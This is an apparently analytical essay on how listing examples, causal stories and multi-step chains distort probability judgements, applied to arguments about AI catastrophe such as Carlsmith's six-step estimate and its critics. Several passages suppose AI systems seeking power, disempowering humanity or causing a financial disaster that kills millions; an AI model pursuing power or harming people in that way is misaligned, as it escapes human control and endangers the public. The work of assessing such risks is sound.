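Across the questions the researchers analysed, the average estimate was 56.2 per cent without an example and 57.3 per cent with a typical one, such as tarantulas. It dropped to 44.6 per cent with an atypical example, such as horses. This drop shows superadditivity, the reverse of the pattern in the causes-of-death experiment. Whether an example is typical depends on the event in the question. Horses are a poor example of a pet that a child might hate, because many children would like one.

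Two further groups memorised a list of words that included the example and then answered the question without it. Both groups averaged about 55 per cent, whether the example was typical or not. Having horses in mind made no difference, so the example affected estimates only when it was part of what people were judging.

Sloman and colleagues later found the same effect with causes of death. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The researchers proposed that people never consider a whole category. When asked about death from disease, people think of common causes, and the list replaces these with less common ones. Listing typical examples changes the estimate little because people would have thought of them anyway.

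An unusual example can also raise an estimate, if it is more probable than the examples it replaces. Suppose people estimate the chance that somebody will eat a piece of fruit today. A tomato is an unusual example of a fruit, but naming it could increase the estimate because so many people eat tomatoes. Sloman and colleagues also found evidence for this prediction. An unusual example therefore lowers an estimate only if it is also improbable.

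Researchers disagree about the effect of typical examples. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman produced both superadditivity and its opposite in one kind of task by varying how typical the examples were. They argue that people who have to think up the possibilities themselves only approximate the correct calculation, and that the examples in the question affect which possibilities they consider.

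The horse result also seems to conflict with Eva and Brooks, whose students rated a diagnosis lower even when the alternatives listed beside it were implausible. Those weak examples strengthened the case they supported, whereas the horses weakened theirs. One difference is that Eva and Brooks named rivals to the outcome people were judging, while the horses were examples of the outcome itself. A disaster might therefore seem less likely when people are given either a far-fetched way of escaping it or a far-fetched way for it to happen. No experiment has tested the two together.

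### Detail that is hard to take in

Detail can also lower an estimate, according to Redden and Frederick, because a list makes an event harder to think about, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. They found this in six studies, especially where people already had the details in mind. For example, anyone who knows what an even number is can see that an even roll of a die means a two, a four or a six, so listing these numbers doesn't remind them of anything and only makes the event more cumbersome to think about.

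This account and support theory can both be right. Any list of possibilities takes effort to read, which can lower the estimate, but a list of forgotten ones also adds evidence, which may raise it. People who follow AI closely would therefore be more likely to lower their estimates after reading a list of familiar dangers, while newcomers could learn enough from the same list to raise theirs. A long chain of premises is harder to take in than a single sentence about catastrophe, but Redden and Frederick studied lists of cases, so applying their result to a series of steps is a guess.

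### Similar and varied lists

The examples in a list also affect one another. In the experiments on variety by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, which included the Italian businessman's trip to a European city, the similar and the varied examples were about equally typical and equally probable, so the difference in estimates came from how the examples were combined. In an experiment with 131 people who judged 12 events, estimates were only about five percentage points higher for varied lists than for lists of similar examples.

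Hadjichristidis and colleagues checked whether people who read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" take the question to be about eastern Europe. They asked 102 people which facts would make a prediction come true, for example whether a trip to Spain would count as a holiday in "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country". The similar and varied lists led to different readings for three of the 12 events, but the effect on probability was about the same for the other nine.

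A lottery question was even harder to misunderstand. People imagined a lottery with tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and someone who had bought every ticket above 50. They judged how likely this person was to win with any of their tickets, and the question gave either 70, 72 and 74 or 57, 74 and 89 as examples. The chance is 50 per cent either way. On a six-point scale, the average rating was 3.68 when the examples were similar numbers and 3.98 when they were spread out.

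The cause is still unknown. Varied examples might remind people of more parts of a category. In an experiment with 494 participants, those who had read a varied list later named examples from slightly more subcategories (2.99 on average, against 2.76), but this did not explain their higher estimates. The number of examples they could think of and how easily they thought of them did not explain the estimates either.

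In a pilot study, some people judged the same events without any examples, and their average fell between the other two. This hints that listing near-identical examples may make a risk seem less serious than listing none, though the pilot had 30 people or fewer in each group.

### Listing the routes to an AI catastrophe

Nobody has run these experiments with AI risk, but they suggest that a list of routes to catastrophe might lower a reader's estimate if she finds them less plausible than the one she had in mind. She may think of AI catastrophe as a war that automated weapons start by mistake, and find that believable. An article that mentions only a system releasing swarms of microscopic robots may replace the war in her mind with something she finds absurd, and so lower her estimate for AI catastrophe of every kind. A premise chain could do the same, since it describes one kind of catastrophe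 in detail. If she thinks it far-fetched that a machine would seek power, she may forget about the war. An unfamiliar route need not lower her estimate if it seems plausible. She may never have considered that people could hand over so many decisions to automated systems that they can no longer take them back, and yet find this more likely than the war.

Percentages add a separate problem if readers average them instead of adding them. The contest essay gives two figures for existential risk from AI, 6 per cent from loss of control and 6 per cent from everything else. A reader who averaged them would estimate the total risk at 6 per cent instead of 12. If the same 12 points were split equally among eight routes, her estimate would be 1.5 per cent. However, the scenarios that Ingendahl and colleagues used had totals of 58 per cent or more, and an estimate that starts at 12 per cent has much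 less room to fall.

In a premise chain, the same mistake raises the estimate instead of lowering it. Carlsmith's probabilities for his six steps average 64 per cent, but their product is about 5 per cent, so a reader who averages them would greatly overestimate the risk.

Small percentages could also undo the reassurance that comes from naming the ways a chain can fail. On Carlsmith's figures, the six ways add up to 95 per cent but average only 16 per cent each, so some readers who see them listed separately may conclude that safety is unlikely.

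Keeping the total beside the list or asking about catastrophe "by any of these routes" should prevent some of these mistakes. But the flea total was a fact that people had to accept, whereas a total for AI risk is somebody's opinion, so a reader who repeats it may just be deferring to the author. To measure the list's own effect, an experimenter would need a comparison group that sees the same total without the list. The experimenter would also have to look at individual answers, because a lower average could mean that most readers became slightly less worried or that a few gave the probability of a single route.

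## The 1982 Poland forecast: how a causal story raises an estimate

In July 1982, 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul took part in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Most were professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. Each group chose from nine categories, from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

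The first group's average was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.) The second figure is more than three times the first, although it should have been no higher. Relations could break down over an invasion of Poland, but also over a spy scandal or a war in the Middle East. The first group's question covered all of these cases, and the second group's covered only one. The pattern violates the conjunction rule:

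P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Here B is the break in relations and A is the invasion. No single forecaster broke the rule, because each saw only one of the questions. Tversky and Kahneman used "fallacy" only for people who compare the two events directly, and called a difference between groups a conjunction "error". They thought separate groups might reflect everyday reasoning more realistically, since people seldom see the long and short versions of a forecast together. Someone who reads a premise chain about AI is in the same position as the second group in Istanbul.

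### What a cause adds

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other outcomes. Students at the University of British Columbia judged the probability of the flood in the table below, and again a different group judged each version.

| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US-Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
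| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil than for Poland because anyone who imagines such a large fall in consumption already thinks of high prices. Their experiments with crimes, including one about a smuggler who killed an employee, supported this. Adding a motive tended to raise the estimate if the motive explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people unprompted. The reason a machine might seek power is not obvious to most newcomers, so whether explaining it raises their estimate should depend on whether they find the explanation believable.

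Tversky and Kahneman suggested that adding a cause raises the estimate because people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge the probability of both. If Soviet troops did enter Poland, a break in relations would be much more likely than in an ordinary year. That conditional probability then serves as an anchor, a starting figure that people adjust too little.

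Their question about heart attacks supports this. Some students estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, and those who committed the fallacy gave an average of 45 per cent. Other students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their average was 59 per cent. If the first group had misread their question as the second one, the two averages should have been about the same. The lower average is consistent with the students starting from the conditional probability and adjusting down only part of the way.

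In another version, 58 per cent of students thought that a Mr F, picked at random from the survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the statement about age concerned an unrelated Mr G, only 29 per cent made the mistake. The separate facts were as probable as before, so the link between age and heart attacks must account for much of the effect.

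Carlsmith's figures are also conditional, and four of the six are 65 per cent or more. A reader who judges the whole story by how likely those steps seem will overestimate its probability.

### Counting each detail as a cost

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, asked how the Istanbul forecasters could have avoided the error when each saw only one of the two questions. He thought the word "and" should have alarmed them, and they should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. Dividing it by 3.4 would only have made the two groups' estimates equal.

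Yudkowsky proposed that people measure the absurdity of each claim in bits, where each bit halves the probability, and then add the bits together. A claim with one chance in two has 1 bit, and a claim with one chance in 16 has 4. If the two claims are independent, together they have 5 bits, or one chance in 32. The result is the same as multiplying the probabilities, but each extra detail adds to the story's absurdity. Carlsmith's six premises total about 4.3 bits, of which the two 40 per cent premises contribute 2.6. He also wanted people to ask for evidence for each detail separately, because an argument for one part of a story does not support the others.

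In a comment on the essay, Nick Tarleton defended the forecasters. He argued that if an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a break, and nobody would have thought of it without a reminder, then the people who read about it knew something the others had overlooked and could reasonably have given a higher estimate. Another commenter replied that the forecasters must still have made a mistake, either by underestimating the chance of a break or by overestimating the chance of an invasion and a break together.

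Poland was under martial law and constantly in the news at the time, so professional analysts are unlikely to have forgotten about it, though they may not have connected it with this question. Tarleton's defence works better for newcomers to AI risk, because most of a premise chain is new to them.

### Estimates that are too high without breaking the rule

Someone can follow the conjunction rule and still give too high an estimate. If one event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and a second has a 50 per cent chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 25 per cent. A person who answers 40 per cent has overestimated it, and one who answers 60 per cent has also committed the conjunction fallacy. Conjunctive overestimation includes both mistakes and is the more relevant concept for a long chain, where the right answer may be far below the probability of even the least likely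 step.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices implied that they judged the combined probability to be too close to the probabilities of the separate events. They therefore overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, cites Bar-Hillel's finding that when three events each had a 25 per cent chance, people put the chance of all three happening at about 15 per cent. The correct answer is 1.6 per cent.

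Practice does not seem to correct this. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) showed 29 students in Basel five boxes of marbles on a screen, each with a different mix of solid-coloured and striped marbles. The students watched 40 marbles come out of each box, then estimated the chance of drawing a solid or striped marble from one box and the chance of drawing particular kinds from two boxes at once. Accurate answers improved their chances of a bonus.

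After watching another 40 marbles from each box, the students were better at telling which pairs were more likely. The correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But they still overestimated the pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 18 the first time. In both rounds, they rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts about half the time.

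Reducing the load on memory helped more. In a second experiment with 41 students, about half could see their own estimates for the single draws written on the boxes while they judged the pairs. They overestimated the pairs by 8 points on average, against 20 points for the students who relied on memory. But in the last round, eight of the 20 students with the written figures broke the conjunction rule in fewer than a tenth of their answers, while six broke it in more than nine-tenths. Seeing the right numbers apparently helps little if someone combines them wrongly. A table of step probabilities in an article about AI might therefore bring some readers' estimates close to the product of those probabilities and leave others' far above it.

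### Resemblance, averaging or noise

In the best-known conjunction experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear protests. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When the description gave only her age and sex, almost everyone obeyed the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

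Tversky and Kahneman explained this by representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" alone. Similarly, an invasion followed by a diplomatic crisis makes a better Cold War story than a diplomatic crisis with no stated reason.

Resemblance can't fully explain the conjunction fallacy. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites experiments in which Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked people about the hair colour and number of eyes of aliens on imaginary planets. Nobody has a mental picture of a typical inhabitant of these planets, but people committed the fallacy as often as they did in the Linda problem.

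Perhaps people average the probabilities of the parts instead of multiplying them. In the version that Nilsson and colleagues tested, the less likely event gets more weight:

estimate for A and B = β × P(A) + (1 − β) × P(B)

Here A is the less likely event, and β is a weight between 0.5 and 1, which they set at 0.8. For independent events with probabilities of 50 and 80 per cent, the formula gives 56 per cent, while the correct answer is 40. People may find this easier than multiplication, because they only have to take most of the smaller number and add a little of the larger one. The formula fitted better than multiplication for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their earlier estimates.

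Averaging could explain the Poland result. By this formula, a forecaster who put the probability of a break in relations at 0.14 per cent and that of an invasion at about 1.8 per cent would put the probability of both at 0.47 per cent. Nobody asked the forecasters about the invasion alone, so this shows only that averaging is a possible explanation.

Averaging also cannot explain some results. An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, so no one who averages should rate a combination above both of its parts. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a runner trying to break four minutes for the mile, 48 per cent thought he was more likely to run a fast second half and finish in under four minutes than to do either one. Costello and Watts add that averaging should produce the fallacy at least half the time for any two events with different probabilities. But Fisk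 and Pidgeon, whom they cite, found it in as few as 10 per cent of answers when both events were unlikely.

Costello and Watts argue that people reason correctly but with random errors. In their model, a person judges a probability by recalling a sample of past cases and counting those in which the event happened. Each case has a small chance, d, of being miscounted, which gives:

average estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

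If the error rate d is 5 per cent, people will on average estimate a true probability of 10 per cent as 14 per cent, and one of 90 per cent as 86 per cent. Errors raise estimates of low probabilities and lower estimates of high ones. Costello and Watts assume that people make more errors with combinations because they are harder to classify. In one set of experiments with coloured shapes, the best-fitting error rates were 5 per cent for single features and 9 per cent for combinations. At those rates, someone whose error-free estimate of an AI catastrophe is 5.1 per cent would give an average estimate of about 10 per cent when judging it as a simple event and 13 per cent when judging it as a combination.

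The model does not easily explain why some people make the same mistake every time. If the fallacy came from random errors, those who commit it most should also be the least consistent. Nilsson and colleagues found no such relationship in their first experiment. In the second, the six students who almost always broke the rule gave the most consistent answers. The model also fits the Istanbul forecasters poorly. With an error rate of 5 per cent, average estimates should not fall below 5 per cent, but theirs were typically well under 1 per cent.

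Some people probably multiply the probabilities of the separate events, at least roughly, while others average them. A causal story could mislead both groups, since it can also change how probable each event seems. All of these accounts imply that most people will judge a chain of steps to be more probable than the product of its steps' probabilities, though the accounts differ on how much more.

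### Averaging Carlsmith's figures

The table below shows how Carlsmith's figures combine as a reader goes through the chain. The third column gives the simple average so far. The fourth applies the weighted formula at each step, combining the new figure with the previous result. This extends the formula, which Nilsson and colleagues tested only on pairs.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure | Simple average | Weighted average | Product |
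|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% | 68% | 52% |
| 3 | 40% | 62% | 46% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 65% | 63% | 49% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 58% | 42% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 95% | 64% | 53% | 5.1% |

Someone who averages the probabilities of the steps gets an estimate at least ten times the product. The averages also rise at steps 2, 4 and 6, where the product falls, most clearly at the last step. That step, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is put at 95 per cent, so it hardly changes the product. But it raises the simple average by 6 points and the weighted average by more than 10. A writer who adds a nearly certain premise for completeness could therefore make the conclusion seem more probable to a reader who averages.

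The same habit of averaging makes a list of separate pathways look too safe, as it may have done for some readers of the flea percentages. Carlsmith's six steps and a list of five pathways at 1 per cent each both come to about 5 per cent, but averaging the individual probabilities gives 64 per cent for the chain and 1 per cent for the list.

Fischhoff found the second error with spinners, discs that are partly black and have an arrow that can stop anywhere. Participants first estimated, quite accurately, the chance that the arrow would stop on black for each of 12 spinners. They then estimated the chance that at least one arrow would do so, and their answers averaged 67 per cent. Their own estimates for the separate spinners implied 99.6 per cent.

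This is consistent with support theory, because a list can raise an estimate and still leave it far below what the separate routes imply, as it did with Hill's search planners.

### What people mean by "probable"

Some psychologists doubt that the Linda problem reveals any failure of reasoning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed out that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible" and "believable". People also expect what they are told to be relevant. A purely mathematical question would not require Linda's life story, so they reasonably conclude that the researcher is asking which description suits her.

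Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich to find out how people understood the word "probability", and 15 of them committed the conjunction fallacy. The students then had to explain the word to an imaginary participant who didn't know the German for it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". In another experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for her description. The share who then violated the conjunction rule fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among students who were thinking aloud.

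Asking for numbers of people had a larger effect. Students read about 200 women like Linda and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect with a question about heart attacks, where the share of people committing the fallacy fell from 65 to 25 per cent when they asked about 100 men instead of percentages. They thought a specific number of people helps students see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer credited the wording instead. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, Linda, was a bank teller, 67 per cent still broke the rule.

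Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the objection about meaning, and several of their experiments were attempts to rule it out:

- They gave doctors cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung. In 91 per cent of the direct comparisons, the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Of 62 doctors, 60 confirmed that they had not taken the single symptom to be the only one.
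- They avoided the word "probability" by letting students bet on sequences of colours from a die with four green faces and two red ones. With real money at stake, 65 per cent bet on green-red-green-red-red-red. They could have had red-green-red-red-red, which appears whenever the longer sequence does.
- They asked students to bet on Linda too. 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller, far fewer than usual but more than half.

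Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that the die problem is also ambiguous, because students may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order.

The two sides later ran experiments together, with a third psychologist as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* that asking about numbers of people alone did not remove the effect. The effect disappeared when they also dropped the unrelated items from the list and replaced "bank tellers and feminists" with clearer phrases, such as "bank tellers who are feminists". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency Estimation and Semantic Ambiguity Do Not Eliminate Conjunction Bias*. They found the effect for Linda and no sign that ambiguous wording caused it, but they found no effect for a second character,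 James. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed.

Wording probably matters less for the Poland forecast than for the Linda problem, where it matters a great deal. The forecasters had no personality sketch to treat as relevant, each saw only one version, and they chose between categories such as 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, which are hard to mistake for degrees of plausibility. The objection is more serious for a survey that asks people whether an AI catastrophe is "probable" after they have read a persuasive account of one, because they may partly be judging the account. Asking about numbers of cases is also harder in such a survey, because there is only one future and no group of 200 to count.

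### From two events to six steps

The causal experiments added one cause to one outcome. A premise chain has several links, so a reader has more chances to meet a step that makes the whole story less believable to her. Tversky and Kahneman found that the conjunction fallacy largely disappears when the parts of a description clash. For example, students thought it less probable that a man was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby than either statement alone.

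Evidence of overestimation comes from chains of three steps. Fischhoff told 115 people, mostly students, about a landfill site containing hazardous chemicals. A person would fall ill only if the chemicals leaked, the person came into contact with them, and the contact caused illness. A spinner without numbers showed the chance of each step, and people estimated the chance that all three would happen. They did this for 12 sets of spinners. The table separates people who broke the conjunction rule in at most two sets from those who broke it in at least ten.

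| Correct answer | Average of all 115 | Rarely broke the rule (57 people) | Nearly always broke it (27 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| 1.6% | 14.1% | 3.3% | 33.7% |
| 12.5% | 29.7% | 13.8% | 55.2% |

The result was the same whether the person at risk was the participant or somebody else. In related experiments, people who saw the probabilities as numbers did no better on average than people who saw spinners. Telling people that the spinners turned one after another did not help either.

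Carlsmith's product of 5 per cent lies between the second and third rows. If the number of steps made no difference, a similar group shown his figures might average between 14 and 30 per cent, with the careful half close to the correct answer and a quarter far above it. This is a rough guess, because the landfill steps were independent and spinners showed how likely each one was, whereas readers of an argument about AI usually have to supply the probabilities themselves. Someone who finds most of the steps unlikely will start from much lower figures.

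The number of steps probably matters. For a combined probability of 5 per cent, two equally likely steps must each have a probability of 22 per cent, while six must each have 61 per cent. A reader who averages the step probabilities would therefore find the longer chain almost three times as likely, although the risk is identical. Fischhoff cites an experiment by Slovic in which people much preferred a gamble that needed four events to a single-event gamble with the same chance of winning. Fischhoff's own question about 12 spinners provides evidence from a longer series. People who say there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one arrow will stop on black imply a 33 per cent chance that all 12 will miss, but their separate estimates imply 0.4 per cent.

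A longer chain could also lower the estimate, because a reader may notice that any step could fail and prevent the catastrophe. The spinner and marble experiments gave people only probabilities to consider, so they can't show how strong this effect would be in an argument that also gives reasons.

Fischhoff concluded that it is better to find a way to show people a small probability directly than to present the risk as a chain of likelier events. An engineer may be able to measure the probability for a landfill, but there is no measured probability of AI catastrophe to replace the chain, and a writer who leaves out the steps also leaves out the reasons for the number.

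## Trump's six stages: does multiplying steps understate a risk?

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. His article, *Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, listed six stages Trump would have to get through. Yudkowsky criticised the article in early 2016 and reported that Silver had given Trump a 50 per cent chance of getting through each stage. Multiplying six halves gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent.

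Trump won the nomination, but that doesn't prove Silver wrong, because events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky had a better test. When he wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages and still had to collect enough delegates and win at the party convention. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing both, but people betting on prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. The bettors had months of news that Silver lacked, so the gap may not come entirely from his method.

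Morris (2016), *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reported that Silver had raised his estimate to only 12 or 13 per cent by early January. Silver later admitted that his early figures were subjective odds, not the output of a statistical model, and said he should have started at 10 to 12 per cent. According to a reader's comment on Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver based this range on six to eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom had lost. If we start by treating every success rate as equally likely, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1 / (n + 2), which is 12.5 per cent after six failures and 10 per cent after eight.

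Sam Wang, an election forecaster at Princeton University, suspected that Silver had picked a number just high enough to reduce his embarrassment. Even so, an estimate without stages made Trump a long shot, so multiplication can explain only part of the miss. Wang thought Silver should have trusted the polls. In *Did data journalism lose*, he wrote that Trump became recognisable as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

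### What passing a stage reveals

Yudkowsky first called Silver's mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people can make it while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy. He later renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy. He described three errors and put most weight on the failure to update on earlier stages. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring, rather than a Trump who would already have beaten expectations four times.

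In the extreme case, six steps that each have a 50 per cent probability are perfectly correlated, so either all of them happen or none does. The chance that all six happen is then 50 per cent, but someone who treats the steps as independent gets 1.6 per cent.

In a less extreme and more realistic case, there is a 50 per cent chance that Trump is a strong campaigner, who passes each stage with a probability of 80 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with a probability of 20 per cent. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is 50 per cent. But each success makes it more likely that he is a strong campaigner.

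| Stage | Chance of passing, given that he passed the earlier ones | Product so far | Product if the stages were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 68% | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 76% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 79% | 20.6% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 80% | 13.1% | 1.6% |

After four successes, a forecaster who reasoned this way would give Trump a 64 per cent chance of passing the last two stages. This is much closer to the market's 74 per cent than to the 25 per cent he would have if the stages were independent. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows how one hidden cause can make the chance of passing all six stages eight times as high as it would be if they were independent.

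Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. Yudkowsky thought that people who imagine a surprising success change their minds much less than people who see one happen.

### Reluctance to go near 100 per cent

A second error comes from people's preference for middling probabilities. Six steps that each have a conditional probability of 90 per cent give the outcome a 53 per cent chance. Somebody who finds 90 per cent too bold and writes 75 per cent for each step gets an overall chance of 18 per cent. Yudkowsky considered this error especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence. A forecaster would have needed about 90 per cent for the delegates and 80 per cent for the convention to match the market's figure for Trump's last two stages. Those estimates would have sounded rash to anyone who had not seen the market.

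The more steps there are, the more probable each must be to reach the same total. For a total of 50 per cent, two equally likely steps must each have a probability of 71 per cent, three must each have 79 per cent and six must each have 89 per cent. Someone who cautiously avoids high probabilities at every step can therefore end up with an overconfidently low total. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

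Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applied this to AI. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will tend towards an overall probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

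Soares also tested himself on two versions of Carlsmith's argument. His quick figures for the three-step version were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. His figures for the six-step version were 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. He took the drop as a sign that he had made the same mistake. However, he rounded the six figures to the nearest 5 points, which alone could produce a gap of that size. Carlsmith's total was about 5 per cent in both versions, but he was trying to keep them consistent, so this is little evidence that he avoided the mistake.

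### Other routes to the same outcome

The third error is to ignore other routes to the outcome. Carlsmith called his own multiplied estimate a lower bound because there might be such routes. Yudkowsky did not think this error had much effect on Silver's forecast, though he said he had often seen it elsewhere.

In Carlsmith's case, Soares was mainly thinking that people might unintentionally release a dangerous system, even one that did not look attractive to use. Carlsmith accepted that such routes exist, but he thought almost any story in which AI takes power from humanity must include his later steps. He did not believe the missing routes made up close to half of the risk. Even if they did make up half, his estimate would only double, from 5 to 10 per cent.

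### Kaufman's defence of the method

The multiplication rule is still correct, so any error must come from the figures people put in or from treating the product as the probability of an outcome that can also happen in other ways.

Yudkowsky was harshest about an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had listed what would have to go right for cryonics to work. In cryonics, a company freezes people when they die in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) rejected the criticisms. He said his probabilities were conditional, as he had stated in a footnote. He had left out other routes because he considered them very unlikely, and put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body, rather than scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1 per cent. He also denied looking for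 reasons to say no, because he had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up and he wanted cryonics to work.

He did concede that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and then think as if one had seen them. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave the example of Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3 per cent chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Adjusting some 30 separate probabilities for discoveries of this kind would be difficult.

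Kaufman mainly objected that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing, one of them Kaufman's own. Testing whether splitting a forecast into steps usually helps or hurts would require many more cases, including successes.

### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

Kaufman's example of multiplying steps successfully was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate what share of potential customers will buy something. They estimate the share of people who will get through each step and multiply those shares. Kaufman thought this worked much better than guessing the final share directly. However, a business can often measure how many customers complete each step, and nobody can take similar measurements for the steps to AI catastrophe.

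A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters, including superforecasters selected for their unusually accurate records, multiplied steps all the time and that nobody there seemed to think it inaccurate. This is one person's recollection, and good forecasters may succeed for other reasons. But the tournament's questions had checkable answers, so a method that regularly underestimated probabilities should have lowered their scores.

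Fischhoff's spinner experiment is more direct evidence. People judged the chance that at least one of 12 arrows would stop on black, and they would have been much closer to the correct answer if they had combined their own separate estimates. The experiment avoided two of the difficulties Yudkowsky described, because the spinners were independent and people could see the probabilities.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a forum post by AronT, argues that multiplying the probabilities of steps gives systematically low answers, mainly because people underestimate how strongly the steps are correlated. AronT was about 75 per cent confident in the post's claims, but had not seen good evidence for the common assertion that multiplied forecasts are too low in practice.

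There is no record of past outcomes against which to check these estimates for AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them, so experts often rely on their best guesses. The successes of multiplication elsewhere show that it can work when people have good information about the steps, but not that Carlsmith's figures are good enough.

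### Which arguments really have several steps?

In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith agreed that correlated steps are a danger but still wanted to split claims up. He thinks some arguments depend on several separate things and others don't, and that a good formulation should show which kind an argument is. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Treating this as a single claim would hide how much it assumes.

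He thought the AI argument needed at least three separate claims: that the technology will arrive by 2070, that making it safe is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it. Someone can doubt each for a different reason. He also thought three steps were too few for anyone to accuse him of adding unnecessary ones to lower the overall probability.

When steps share a cause, Carlsmith suggests making that cause a premise. A forecaster would first estimate how likely Trump was to be an effective campaigner, then how likely he was to win if he was and if he wasn't. Carlsmith found it harder to name a shared cause for AI. For example, the difficulty of making systems safe does not obviously depend on how soon they arrive. One of his better candidates was that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. Each step that came true would then be a reason to trust Yudkowsky's view of the next.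 AronT similarly argues that people often estimate a risk because somebody else has given a higher figure, and that each stage that comes true is evidence for that person's view.

An early step can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it. He expected such a disaster to lead to research bans and intense international cooperation, which would lower the chance that humanity later lost all power. Soares generally expected people to waste warnings, as he thought they had done with the coronavirus pandemic. He agreed that a disaster like Carlsmith's might be an exception, but predicted that it would not happen, because few systems would be powerful enough to do so much damage but too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this last point and was considering changing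 his probability for step 5, in which a trillion-dollar disaster grows until it disempowers humanity. Whether the steps reinforce or weaken one another therefore depends on facts about AI and governments.

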